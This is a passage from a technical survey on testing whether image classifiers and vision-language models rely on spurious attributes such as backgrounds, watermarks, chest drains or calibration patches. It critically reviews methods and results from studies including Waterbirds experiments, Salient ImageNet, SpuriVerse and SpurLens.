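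An average can also hide changes that cancel out, so it helps to count how many predictions changed in each direction. Even that count can miss an attribute if the model can rely on several. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which a watermark agreed with the label 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time. It classified 99.6% of test birds correctly when both agreed with the label, 97.3% when only the watermark disagreed, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. The watermark therefore seems to affect accuracy by only about 2 points when tested alone, but it lowers accuracy by about 25 points when the background also disagrees with the label.

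Measuring changes in the score is more sensitive than measuring changes in the predicted class. Suppose the bird adds 1 to the score for the right class, and the background and watermark each add 2 when they agree with the label and subtract 2 when they do not. Reversing either one lowers the score from 5 to 1, but the prediction stays correct. When Alavi gave a network eight such attributes, a test that counted changed predictions found none in three of five runs, whereas a test based on scores found all eight.

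### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested background swaps on ImageNet. They grouped pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes:

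| Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Plain black | 84.1% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background as the difference in accuracy between images given a new background from the same class and images given one from a random class, which is 14.3 points here. Accuracy falls by 20.7 points from the original images to those with random backgrounds, but 6.4 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the same class. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, and the network may react to those. The difference between the same-class and random-class versions was 13 to 22 points for the networks they trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. They could not fully explain why the second group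 relied on backgrounds less, as training on finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points.

Two of their other figures are easy to misread. They estimate that a network trained on a smaller set needs the background for about 35% of images, which are those it classifies correctly at first but incorrectly after a random background swap. This estimate doesn't control for the effect of swapping in a background from the same class. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and to 53.6% with random ones, so over a third of the fall was not due to a change in the background's class. They also found that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified if the background was chosen to cause an error. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, and even a model that relies fairly weakly on the background could fail on one of them.

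Plain backgrounds avoid having to choose a new scene, but they produce images unlike any in training. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise as three separate controls. If accuracy differs a lot between them, part of the effect comes from the replacement and not from the missing scene. An unfamiliar background would normally lower accuracy, so the gain that Kirichenko and colleagues saw on plain grey is hard to explain as an artefact of the replacement. Pasting an object onto a new background is a milder change for a Waterbirds classifier than for an ImageNet one, because every Waterbirds image is already a composite.

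### Pasting a watermark

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures do. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, onto every validation picture. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the watermark, since text over the middle of a picture should make the object harder to recognise. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" across all pictures rose from 0.07% to 7.6%.

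The model's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its reliance on the watermark to recognize cartons probably explains only part of the drop. If the probability of "carton" rose by less than 8 points, most of the 27-point loss must have come from images misclassified as something else. Some of these errors may have occurred because the text covered the objects.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) ran what amounts to a control for this. They put seven random characters of one type (Chinese, Latin, Hindi or Arabic numerals) at a random place in 998 pictures, and measured how well each class score of 20 networks separated marked from unmarked pictures. Chinese characters had a clearly larger effect than the other three types, although all four would cover a similar area. The other types most affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a legitimate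 clue. Chinese characters also affected "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. A class score can respond without becoming the highest, however, so GoogLeNet wouldn't necessarily mistake things for 285 different objects.

Li and colleagues found an effect in every model they tested, with an average gain of 26.7 points on cartons. The evidence is weaker for CLIP. Its gain was 12 to 16 points, or six to eight of the 50 validation pictures in the class, and its average probability for "carton" over all classes rose by at most 0.03 points.

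The watermark may not be the only such attribute. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that SpRAy, the method that found the source tag on the horse photographs, had pointed to the carton watermark when applied to an older network, VGG-16. It also reports that carton pictures often have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. A test that changes only the middle of the picture would miss any reliance on these.

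Reliance on different attributes is also hard to compare. *MiMu* (2025) concludes that networks trained on ImageNet-9 rely more on backgrounds than on watermarks, but this comparison depends on how large and visible the watermark is, because a watermark changes much less of the picture than a new background does.

### Generating and editing images from text

Most attributes are harder to add to an image than a watermark, so several teams use image generators. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models Using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) generates pictures of a class, clusters and captions those the classifier gets wrong, and generates more from those captions to see whether the errors recur. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) first uses the dataset's own pictures to teach the generator a new "word" for each class, so that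 a request for the class in snow produces objects like those in the dataset.

Both methods can produce any number of images of rare combinations, but the images with and without the attribute show different objects. If the generator draws smaller gulls in forests than at sea, bird size again varies with the background. LANCE (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real photo. A language model changes a detail in the photo's caption, and an image editor changes the photo to match. This comes closer to the formula above, if the editor changes nothing else.

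Alavi found that InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction, redrew the bird in 79% of its edits on Waterbirds. A vision-language model was supposed to reject such edits, but the bird had changed in 64% of the edits it accepted. When Alavi had a generator repaint only the area outside the bird, none of the accepted edits altered the bird.

The remaining problem was that many edits did nothing. The checking model accepted 88% of the repainted pictures, yet only 53% of these had the type of background requested. If edits work on a share $q$ of the images, and their success is unrelated to how the classifier treats an image, the measured effect is

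$$\hat\tau_{\text{measured}}\approx q\,\tau$$

An effect of 0.38 would shrink to 0.20 with $q=0.53$. One can correct for this by checking a sample of edits by hand, but without that check one can't tell whether the edit failed or the model does not rely on the attribute.

Some attributes are hard to separate from the object. To test whether a CelebA hair-colour classifier relies on gender, Alavi had the editor change the person's gender. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but in a second check, 11 of 33 edits were judged to have also changed the person's hair colour or identity, so Alavi discarded the result. Generators have also learned correlations of their own. Xiao and colleagues avoided using one to fill the holes left by removed objects because it might have learned to put an insect on a flower.

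Alavi also found that a test can "confirm" an edit that should have no effect. The test used the pictures with the highest and lowest scores and compared each edit with a slight blur or change in brightness. Of 30 placebo edits that kept the attribute the same, such as replacing one forest with another, 10 passed. A new background changes far more of the picture than a slight blur does, and pictures chosen for their extreme scores tend to score closer to the average after any large change. When Alavi also required each edit to have a larger effect than a placebo of the same kind, none of 64 further placebos passed. The real swaps on Waterbirds still passed, lowering the score for the correct class relative to the other by about 9, compared with about 2 for the placebo.

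### Changing features inside the model

Changing a model's internal features avoids the traces that image editing leaves. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) do this in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* with concept circuits, graphs of how features in different layers of a vision transformer influence each other. They obtain the features by training a second network to imitate part of the transformer's computation using only a few of its 6,144 features per layer at a time. A person can then guess what a feature represents from the images that activate it most.

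For a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds, they traced one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits represent birds and features in only one represent the background. They then set the background features to their average values.

| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
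| None | 98% | 48% |
| Background features | 95% | 71% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 100% | 22% |

The random removal is an important control. It lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 26 points, a larger change than the chosen removal produced, so not every removal improves accuracy. But both removals might simply shift the classifier towards one answer. Removing the background features made it predict "waterbird" more often for both kinds of bird on land. If it had come to rely less on the background, its accuracy should also have improved on landbirds over water, while a general shift towards "waterbird" would have lowered it. Chen, Li and Peng report accuracy only for birds on land, so either explanation is possible.

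Their way of choosing features could also remove parts of the bird. Most training birds on water are waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit and count as background. As with concept bottlenecks, one would have to change the background in the image and check that these features respond. Setting features to their averages can also create combinations that no real image would produce.

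They also search for spurious attributes automatically, by looking for features that strongly influence a class but are rarely active together with it. This flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Both are plausible but still need an image test, and the researchers caution that the graphs do not fully capture causal relations. *SwordBench* (2026) evaluates changes to a model's internals by writing the name of another class, such as "church", across a picture. It keeps only the combinations that already cause a large drop in accuracy, so the internal change has a known effect to remove.

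### Attribution maps when nobody suspects the attribute

An attribution map takes much less work than any of these experiments, but a highlighted watermark is not proof that the model uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested attribution maps on models whose reliance on a spurious signal they knew. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class. To establish reliance, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the signal's class. They classed a network as spurious if it moved more than 85% of these images and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

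They then compared explanations from the two kinds of network. Someone who does not know about the tag may well look only at images without it. On those images, the explanations did not reliably distinguish a spurious network from a normal one. Attribution maps also highlighted signals that the network did not use. When the researchers knew the signal and included it in the image, the maps detected visible signals such as the tag but worked less well for the blur.

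In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, saw explanations of a dog classifier and rated whether they would recommend it for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only one method helped, and only for visible signals. That method measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user names in advance.

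Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple shapes, and then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. When the spurious signal was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time from attribution maps and 89% from lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it had learned from the explanations of 140 networks labelled as spurious or normal for that signal, and somebody auditing a single network for an unknown attribute has no such examples.

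These results are compatible with SpRAy's success on the horse photographs. Many of those photographs contained the source tag, so the attribution maps could highlight it, but researchers still had to edit the photographs to establish that the model relied on the tag. Attribution maps are therefore useful for choosing what to edit, as long as the images include the attribute. A map that highlights only the bird is weak evidence that the model ignores everything else, and the model may not rely on a tag that a map highlights.

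### From "bamboo" to a tested claim

Suppose caption mining returns "bamboo" for the waterbirds that a classifier misses. The following procedure would test whether the classifier relies on it.

1. Write down the claim and its main rivals before looking at more pictures. The claim is that bamboo behind a waterbird makes the model less likely to recognise it. The rivals are that any land background does so, and that the birds in front of bamboo happen to be small or partly hidden.
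2. Label bamboo by hand in a fresh sample, and compare errors on all the waterbirds with bamboo to errors on the rest. Ravuru and Srivastava run a similar screen on text before they edit anything, because their edits take more work than counting. A small gap is a reason to test other keywords first, though a rare attribute may have too few pictures for the comparison to mean much.
3. Choose waterbirds at random, without regard to the model's scores. Cut out each bird and paste it, at the same size and position, onto a water scene, a second water scene, a broadleaf forest and a bamboo forest. The second water scene is the placebo.
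4. Have someone who cannot see the predictions check that the bird is intact and the background is the intended one. Count the rejected edits for each background, since a high rate for one of them could bias the comparison.
5. Calculate the average effect of each change, in scores as well as in correct answers, and compare it with the placebo. Correct for the number of keywords tested.

With 200 birds, the results might look like this:

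| Background | Correct | Change from first water scene |
|---|---|---|
| First water scene | 196 | – |
| Second water scene | 195 | −0.5 points |
| Broadleaf forest | 124 | −36 points |
| Bamboo forest | 120 | −38 points |

Moving the birds from water to bamboo lowers recognition by 38 points, while the placebo barely changes it. If the birds' size were responsible, all four rows would be about equal. But bamboo is only 2 points worse than broadleaf forest. A sign test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. If the model recognises 10 birds only in front of the broadleaf forest and 6 only in front of the bamboo, the test gives p = 0.45.

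The original claim was therefore too specific. Alavi's test could not have shown this because it used the same edit, a swap between land and water, for three of its Waterbirds hypotheses: "bamboo", "vegetation" and "waterfront scenes". All three passed with identical numbers. In this example, the broadleaf forest result supports the more accurate claim that the model relies on whether the background is land or water, and that "bamboo" appeared in the captions because it was the land background in many of the pictures.

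## How many suspected attributes were confirmed in real datasets

The numbers in the bamboo example are made up, but a few studies start from a list of suspected attributes in a real dataset and report how many were confirmed. They cover ImageNet, medical images and models that answer questions about pictures. Their standard for confirmation ranges from a person's reading of a heatmap to an experiment on the image.

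### Influential neurons in ImageNet

For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took their candidates from the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes in the pixels. Such "robust" networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but their individual neurons tend to respond to things a person can recognise. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi ranked the neurons by average activation times the weight connecting the neuron to the class score, and kept the top five, for a total of 1,160 candidates.

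Five crowd workers judged each candidate. They saw the five images that most activated the candidate's neuron, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. They said whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 candidates (14%) in 93 classes, most workers chose a separate object or the background. In three classes ("space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt"), this was true of all five candidates.

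The 14% is the share of neurons that workers judged to respond to something other than part of the object, not the share of suspicions that turned out to be right. Slice discovery usually starts with an attribute that a person can name, without establishing whether the model uses it. Here, the neurons were selected because the robust network used them, and workers decided only whether each one responded to part of the object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the procedure to all 1,000 classes, with a similar result of 630 spurious candidates out of 5,000 (13%), in 357 classes. When workers checked larger sets of images, they confirmed that 547 of the 630 neurons (87%) kept responding to the same thing. This supports the names people gave the attributes, but it does not test whether an ordinary classifier relies on them.

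Singla and Feizi did test an ordinary ResNet-50 on the smaller set. For each candidate, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated the neuron most and added noise where the heatmap was bright:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $m$ is the heatmap with values between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.25, which leaves the content recognisable. The network classified 95.4% of clean drake (male duck) images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the duck regions lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

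In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object. Because this test changes the image, those 34 classes are better evidence of reliance than the workers' judgements. But the criterion is lenient, because it compares the spurious region where noise does the most damage with the part of the object where it does the least. A class could therefore pass because one part of the object, such as a wing, hardly matters. Heatmaps can also spill over onto the object, and noise adds its own texture.

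### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Another test is to find pictures that show the attribute without the object. If a classifier still predicts the object, the attribute alone may be enough to produce that prediction. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this with real photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

Their candidates are combinations of neurons in another robust ResNet-50. For class $k$, they multiply each number in an image's embedding by its weight in the class score. This gives a vector $\psi_k(x)$ whose entries add up to the score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ along which this vector varies most among the training images of the class. Each direction contributes

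$$\alpha_l(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\;v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x)-m_k\big)$$

to the score, where $m_k$ is the average of $\psi_k$ over the class and $v_{lj}$ is the $j$-th entry of $v_l$. One of the directions for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images of that class.

For each direction, the team started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise $\alpha_l$. For each class, they kept the ten directions whose generated images the network assigned to that class most confidently, giving 10,000 candidates. A researcher marked a candidate as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. This review took about 13 hours. A second person then removed the doubtful cases, leaving 322 candidates in 233 classes.

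One procedure found spurious attributes in 36% of ImageNet's classes and the other in 23%. The difference is partly due to stricter rules, but the procedures also considered different candidate attributes. For example, the earlier procedure missed the bird feeder as a spurious attribute for hummingbirds because the five neurons it examined for that class responded to rather similar pictures.

For 100 of the 322 attributes, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs per attribute, all showing it without the object. They kept only photographs that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers assigned to the object's class. Because they selected for these errors, 100 out of 322 is not a success rate.

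The collection is more informative about classifiers that had no part in the selection. For each class, the team computes an AUC, here the probability that a random test image of the class gets a higher score for it than a random photograph with only the attribute. A classifier that did not rely on the attribute should come close to 1. These are averages over the 100 classes:

| Classifier | Trained first on | ImageNet accuracy | AUC |
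|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet only | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet with 21,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | 2 billion web images with text | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | A mix of large image collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

With the first ConvNeXt-L, the photograph without the object gets the higher score in about one pair in five. Training on the larger version of ImageNet halves that rate. One likely reason is that the larger version has separate classes for some of the attributes, including bird feeders, so the network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird.

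These classifiers have to choose one of 1,000 classes, and "bird feeder" is not among them. "Hummingbird" may be the most sensible answer for a picture of an empty feeder, and its predicted probability will be high because no other class fits better. The evidence is stronger when the picture contains something that does have a class. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder that all four of their classifiers labelled as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. They also report that classifiers mistake many fountains with a water jet for fireboats.

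Chen, Li and Peng's concept circuits raised the same suspicion about feeders, and another about graffiti and freight cars. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found photographs of graffiti, with no freight car in them, that all four classifiers labelled as freight cars. This makes both suspicions more credible, although Chen, Li and Peng studied a different network.

The team also reduced the effect inside the network by subtracting the marked directions' positive contributions from the class score. This raised the robust network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The gain is only about a third of what was needed to reach an AUC of 1, so the network must also be responding to something in these photographs that the marked directions do not capture.

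### Chest drains and ECG cables

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an error gap related to chest drains. Rudolph and colleagues came closer to showing that classifiers rely on drains by comparing patients who had only a drain with patients who had only a collapsed lung. Later, in *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) came to drains while investigating why classifiers for collapsed lung perform differently on men and women even after training on equal numbers of each.

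They clustered the classifier's embeddings separately for patients with and without the disease. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). The best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had a drain. As printed, drains were more common than average in the worst cluster of diseased patients, which is the opposite of what a drain shortcut would produce. This may be a slip, because their next result points the other way. The model was consistently more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present. This held for men and women, and for patients with and without the disease.

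In CheXpert, one of the two datasets Olesen and colleagues used, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A model that relies on drains would therefore raise more false alarms for men. When they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC between men and women was no longer significant (p > 0.1, compared with p < 0.001 before). This supports their explanation, but a smaller difference may still exist without being significant. Balancing also changes which patients are in the test set without changing their X-rays.

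The same method suggested a new attribute for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In the best and worst clusters, the team labelled 100 X-rays each for ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor:

| Patients | Cables in best cluster | Cables in worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

A model that treats cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. But patients on a heart monitor are probably sicker than others and more likely to be lying in bed for the X-ray, and the model could be responding to either difference. The only evidence for cables is how common they are in each cluster. The other attribute in this study has support from a further test, but neither has support from edited images.

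*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (February 2026) adds radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each X-ray to Domino's clustering. Its experiments use planted failures, so they don't measure how often suspected attributes are confirmed in real datasets. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier for collapsed lung on data in which medical devices were correlated with the absence of the disease. Precision-at-10 was 0.57 with images alone, 0.57 with images and reports, and 0.64 with images and technical data. The baseline without clustering, which is the planted slice's share of all errors, was 0.47.

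The framework names a slice by finding words that are more common in text about misclassified X-rays than in text about correctly classified ones. For the devices, it returned words such as "tube" and "line". In another experiment, the planted attribute was a frontal view and the framework returned "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so a radiologist could work out the connection, but someone who took the word literally might test the wrong attribute.

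### Coloured patches on skin photographs

For one medical attribute, researchers did change the image. Many benign lesions in the public ISIC archive have a coloured calibration patch beside them in the photograph. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, found these patches with a vision-language model that they had trained to write more distinctive descriptions of images. The model writes 16 descriptions of each training image, and CLIP scores each description $c$ by how well it picks out its own image $x$ from a batch of 1,300:

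$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c\cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are the CLIP embeddings of the description and the image, and $\tau$ is a constant. "A small bird" scores low because it fits many pictures, while a description of the bird's wing markings scores higher. Further training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions. The team used only unlabelled wildlife photographs for this training. When they applied the model to 29,967 skin images, its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although the team had supplied no names or labels for patches.

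Their skin classifier is a linear model that uses the similarity between an image and each phrase. When they inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly, it misclassified 74.9% of them. An ordinary test set could hardly have revealed this, because the patches come from a collection of benign lesions and few or no malignant lesions would have one. Sohoni and colleagues' clusters had separated skin photographs with a patch from those without, but accuracy on existing photographs could not show how adding a patch would affect the classification of a malignant lesion.

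The model named the patches unprompted, but its phrases also described everything else in the photographs. Xiang and colleagues used known labels for the patch collection to choose the ten groups of phrases that best identified it. Without those labels, someone would have had to read through the phrases and suspect "orange circular marker".

They then removed 6,463 training images that matched the chosen phrases and retrained the linear model. Of the removed images, 95.5% had a patch, and these made up 83.4% of all images with a patch. After retraining, inserting a patch still caused errors on 59.9% of the malignant lesions that the new model had classified correctly, so most of the effect remained. These figures imply that about 1,200 images with patches were still in the training set, which may have been enough for the model to learn the correlation. The inserted patch might also disturb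 the classifier simply because it is a foreign object. Inserting a plain grey disc of the same size would have measured that effect.

The 15-point improvement may also be due to a change in class balance. Nearly all the removed images show benign lesions, so the model was retrained on a larger proportion of malignant ones and may classify more lesions as malignant whether or not there is a patch. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would have shown how much of the improvement came from this change.

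### SpuriVerse: from 11,225 errors to 124 attributes

Multimodal language models take a picture and a question and write an answer. They learn from enormous collections of web data without a fixed list of classes, so an auditor can't simply look up which attributes correlated with the right answer in training. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from errors instead, and they report how many cases were left after each step:

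| Step | Left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks | 55,911 | |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 | 20% |
| GPT-4o attributed the error to a spurious attribute | 1,717 | 15% |
| A person agreed | 194 | 11% |
| Synthetic images confirmed it | 124 | 64% |

People rejected almost nine in ten of the explanations that GPT-4o proposed. The prompt may be partly responsible. It included the claim that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation" and a request for two attributes, and a language model can nearly always find something in a picture to fit such a request.

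In the last step, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene, one with the suspected attribute and one without, for a question whose correct answer was the same in both. For a question about the weather, it might describe a sunny street with and without a person holding an umbrella. An image generator drew ten pictures of each, and people checked them. The attribute counted as confirmed if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the attribute.

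With ten pictures on each side, a 30-point difference is three pictures. If a model had a 50% chance of being right on every picture, with or without the attribute, a difference that large in the expected direction would occur 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would show it 34% of the time. If the chance of being right were 90%, the 34% would fall to about 9%. Since 64% of the attributes passed, most of the effects are probably real, but some of the 124 are likely due to chance. The pictures with and without the attribute also show different scenes. A more crowded picture may be harder whatever the extra object is, and the test did not include a harmless extra object for comparison.

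Some of the 124 would not count as spurious attributes in most other studies. One category is "visual resemblance", such as mistaking a mannequin for a person. This is an ordinary recognition error, since a mannequin looks like a person rather than merely appearing near people. In the largest category, with 37% of the cases, the model is asked about a less prominent part of the picture but answers about the most prominent one.

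Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original pictures | Synthetic pictures with the attribute | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
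| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scores low on the original pictures because the questions were selected from those it had already answered wrongly. The other models were not used in the selection, so their below-chance scores show that they also tend to choose the same wrong answers. The ordinary questions are a poor baseline for measuring reliance on the attribute because they may be easier for other reasons. The synthetic pictures of the same scenes without the attribute would be a better baseline.

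When the team instructed GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. They also trained a small Qwen model on the synthetic pictures for some of the attributes and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on the original pictures but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. The team suggests that models need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. However, the obvious answer was wrong in all the synthetic training examples, so the model may have learned to avoid obvious answers.

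### MM-SpuBench and SpurLens

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) is much larger, with 2,400 questions, but it does not test whether the attributes affect a model's answers. It uses photographs that CLIP misclassified. GPT-4 listed attributes of the true class and of the class CLIP had wrongly chosen, and a version of GPT-4 that can process images used these lists to write multiple-choice questions. The final set excludes questions that people found unreasonable. None of the photographs was edited to add or remove an attribute, so a wrong answer might simply mean that the photograph is hard.

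GPT-4o answered 78.0% of the questions correctly, Claude 3 Opus 77.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%. InstructBLIP, a small open model, got 22.6%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A guessing model's low score would look like extreme bias, but it doesn't show that the model relies on anything. GPT-4o did worst on questions about relative size (60.9%) and much better on those about backgrounds (80.6%), but the pictures may differ in difficulty. People rejected most of GPT-4o's explanations in SpuriVerse, which is a reason to be cautious about attributes that haven't been tested further.

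*SpurLens* uses GPT-4 to propose up to 32 objects that often appear near a target object, such as a feeder near a bird. An object detector ranks real photographs by how clearly they show each proposed object. SpurLens then asks the model being tested whether the target is present in the 50 or 100 highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs, and reports the object with the largest gap in recognition between the two groups. On MS-COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the targets with the reported object and 67.6% without it. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%.

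Reporting only the largest gap inflates these differences. If a model recognises an object 90% of the time regardless of what is nearby, and each group has 100 photographs, the difference between groups has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The largest of 32 independent differences would then average about 9 points. Qwen3.5's average gap is 10.5 points. The inflation is smaller in practice because filters leave fewer than 32 attributes and many of them overlap. The paper's comparison with a random baseline also indicates that the gaps are more than noise. Still, the size of a gap is a poor estimate of the attribute's effect. Choosing the attribute on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the rest would avoid this inflation.

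Like Neuhaus and colleagues, the program uses photographs without the target, but it does not select them for having fooled a model. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the target in 11.2% of the MS-COCO photographs with the attribute and 1.4% of those without it. The corresponding rates for Qwen3.5 were 6.8% and 0.3%. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the parts of each image containing the target before an older model, Qwen2-VL, processed it. The model still reported the target in 35% of the MS-COCO photographs with the attribute and 15% of those without it. Some of these answers may come from the shape of the hole, but that would not obviously explain the difference between the two groups.

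The most direct evidence of reliance on spurious attributes in *SpurLens* comes from Waterbirds. Its test images are balanced composites, so the birds themselves should be similar on land and on water. A Qwen model correctly classified 94.6% of waterbirds on water but 81.4% on land, and 96.0% of landbirds on land but 64.0% on water. It therefore answered "waterbird" more often on water backgrounds for both kinds of bird. On CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognised blond hair in 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, so the dataset's best-known error slice had almost disappeared.

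These scores describe models from 2024 to early 2026, and stronger recent models may behave differently. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Three models with similar ImageNet accuracies, between 83.0% and 85.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Worst-group accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters (0.05) and moderately correlated with the amount of training data (0.41). An attribute confirmed in one model is therefore still only suspected in another, particularly if the two were trained on different data.

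### Why these counts do not give one rate

The studies that report both a starting number and a final number are:

| Study | Started with | Kept | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 neurons | 160 (14%) | Workers judged that it was not part of the object |
| *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* | 5,000 neurons | 630 (13%) | Same |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 directions | 322 (3%) | Two people, with stricter rules |
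| Singla and Feizi | 93 classes | 34 (37%) | Noise on the attribute did more harm than noise on part of the object |
| Yang and colleagues | 194 attributes | 124 (64%) | Lower accuracy on synthetic pictures with the attribute |

The 14% and 13% come from the same procedure and can be compared. The 3% measures something similar, but with stricter rules and twice as many candidates per class. All three depend on people's judgement of what a feature represents. They are unrelated to Johnson and colleagues' 51%, which is the share of people's conclusions about a slice that correctly predicted a higher error rate.

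The result most comparable to SpuriVerse's 64% comes from text, where Ravuru and Srivastava found that one language model used nine of ten correlated patterns and another used six. Both studies changed the attribute and checked whether the answers changed. But Ravuru and Srivastava started with correlations in a dataset, whereas people had discarded most of the SpuriVerse candidates before the test. The SpuriVerse rate is 7% of GPT-4o's 1,717 proposals and 1% of all 11,225 errors. The 7% is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a language model's explanation of an error, because the 64% applies only to explanations that a person has already checked.

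The medical studies are too small to give meaningful percentages. They cover drains, cables and patches, and researchers tend to publish the attributes that turned out to matter. An attribute may also go unconfirmed because the test is limited. Singla and Feizi note that heatmaps cannot show attributes that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. These attributes are also among the hardest to edit.

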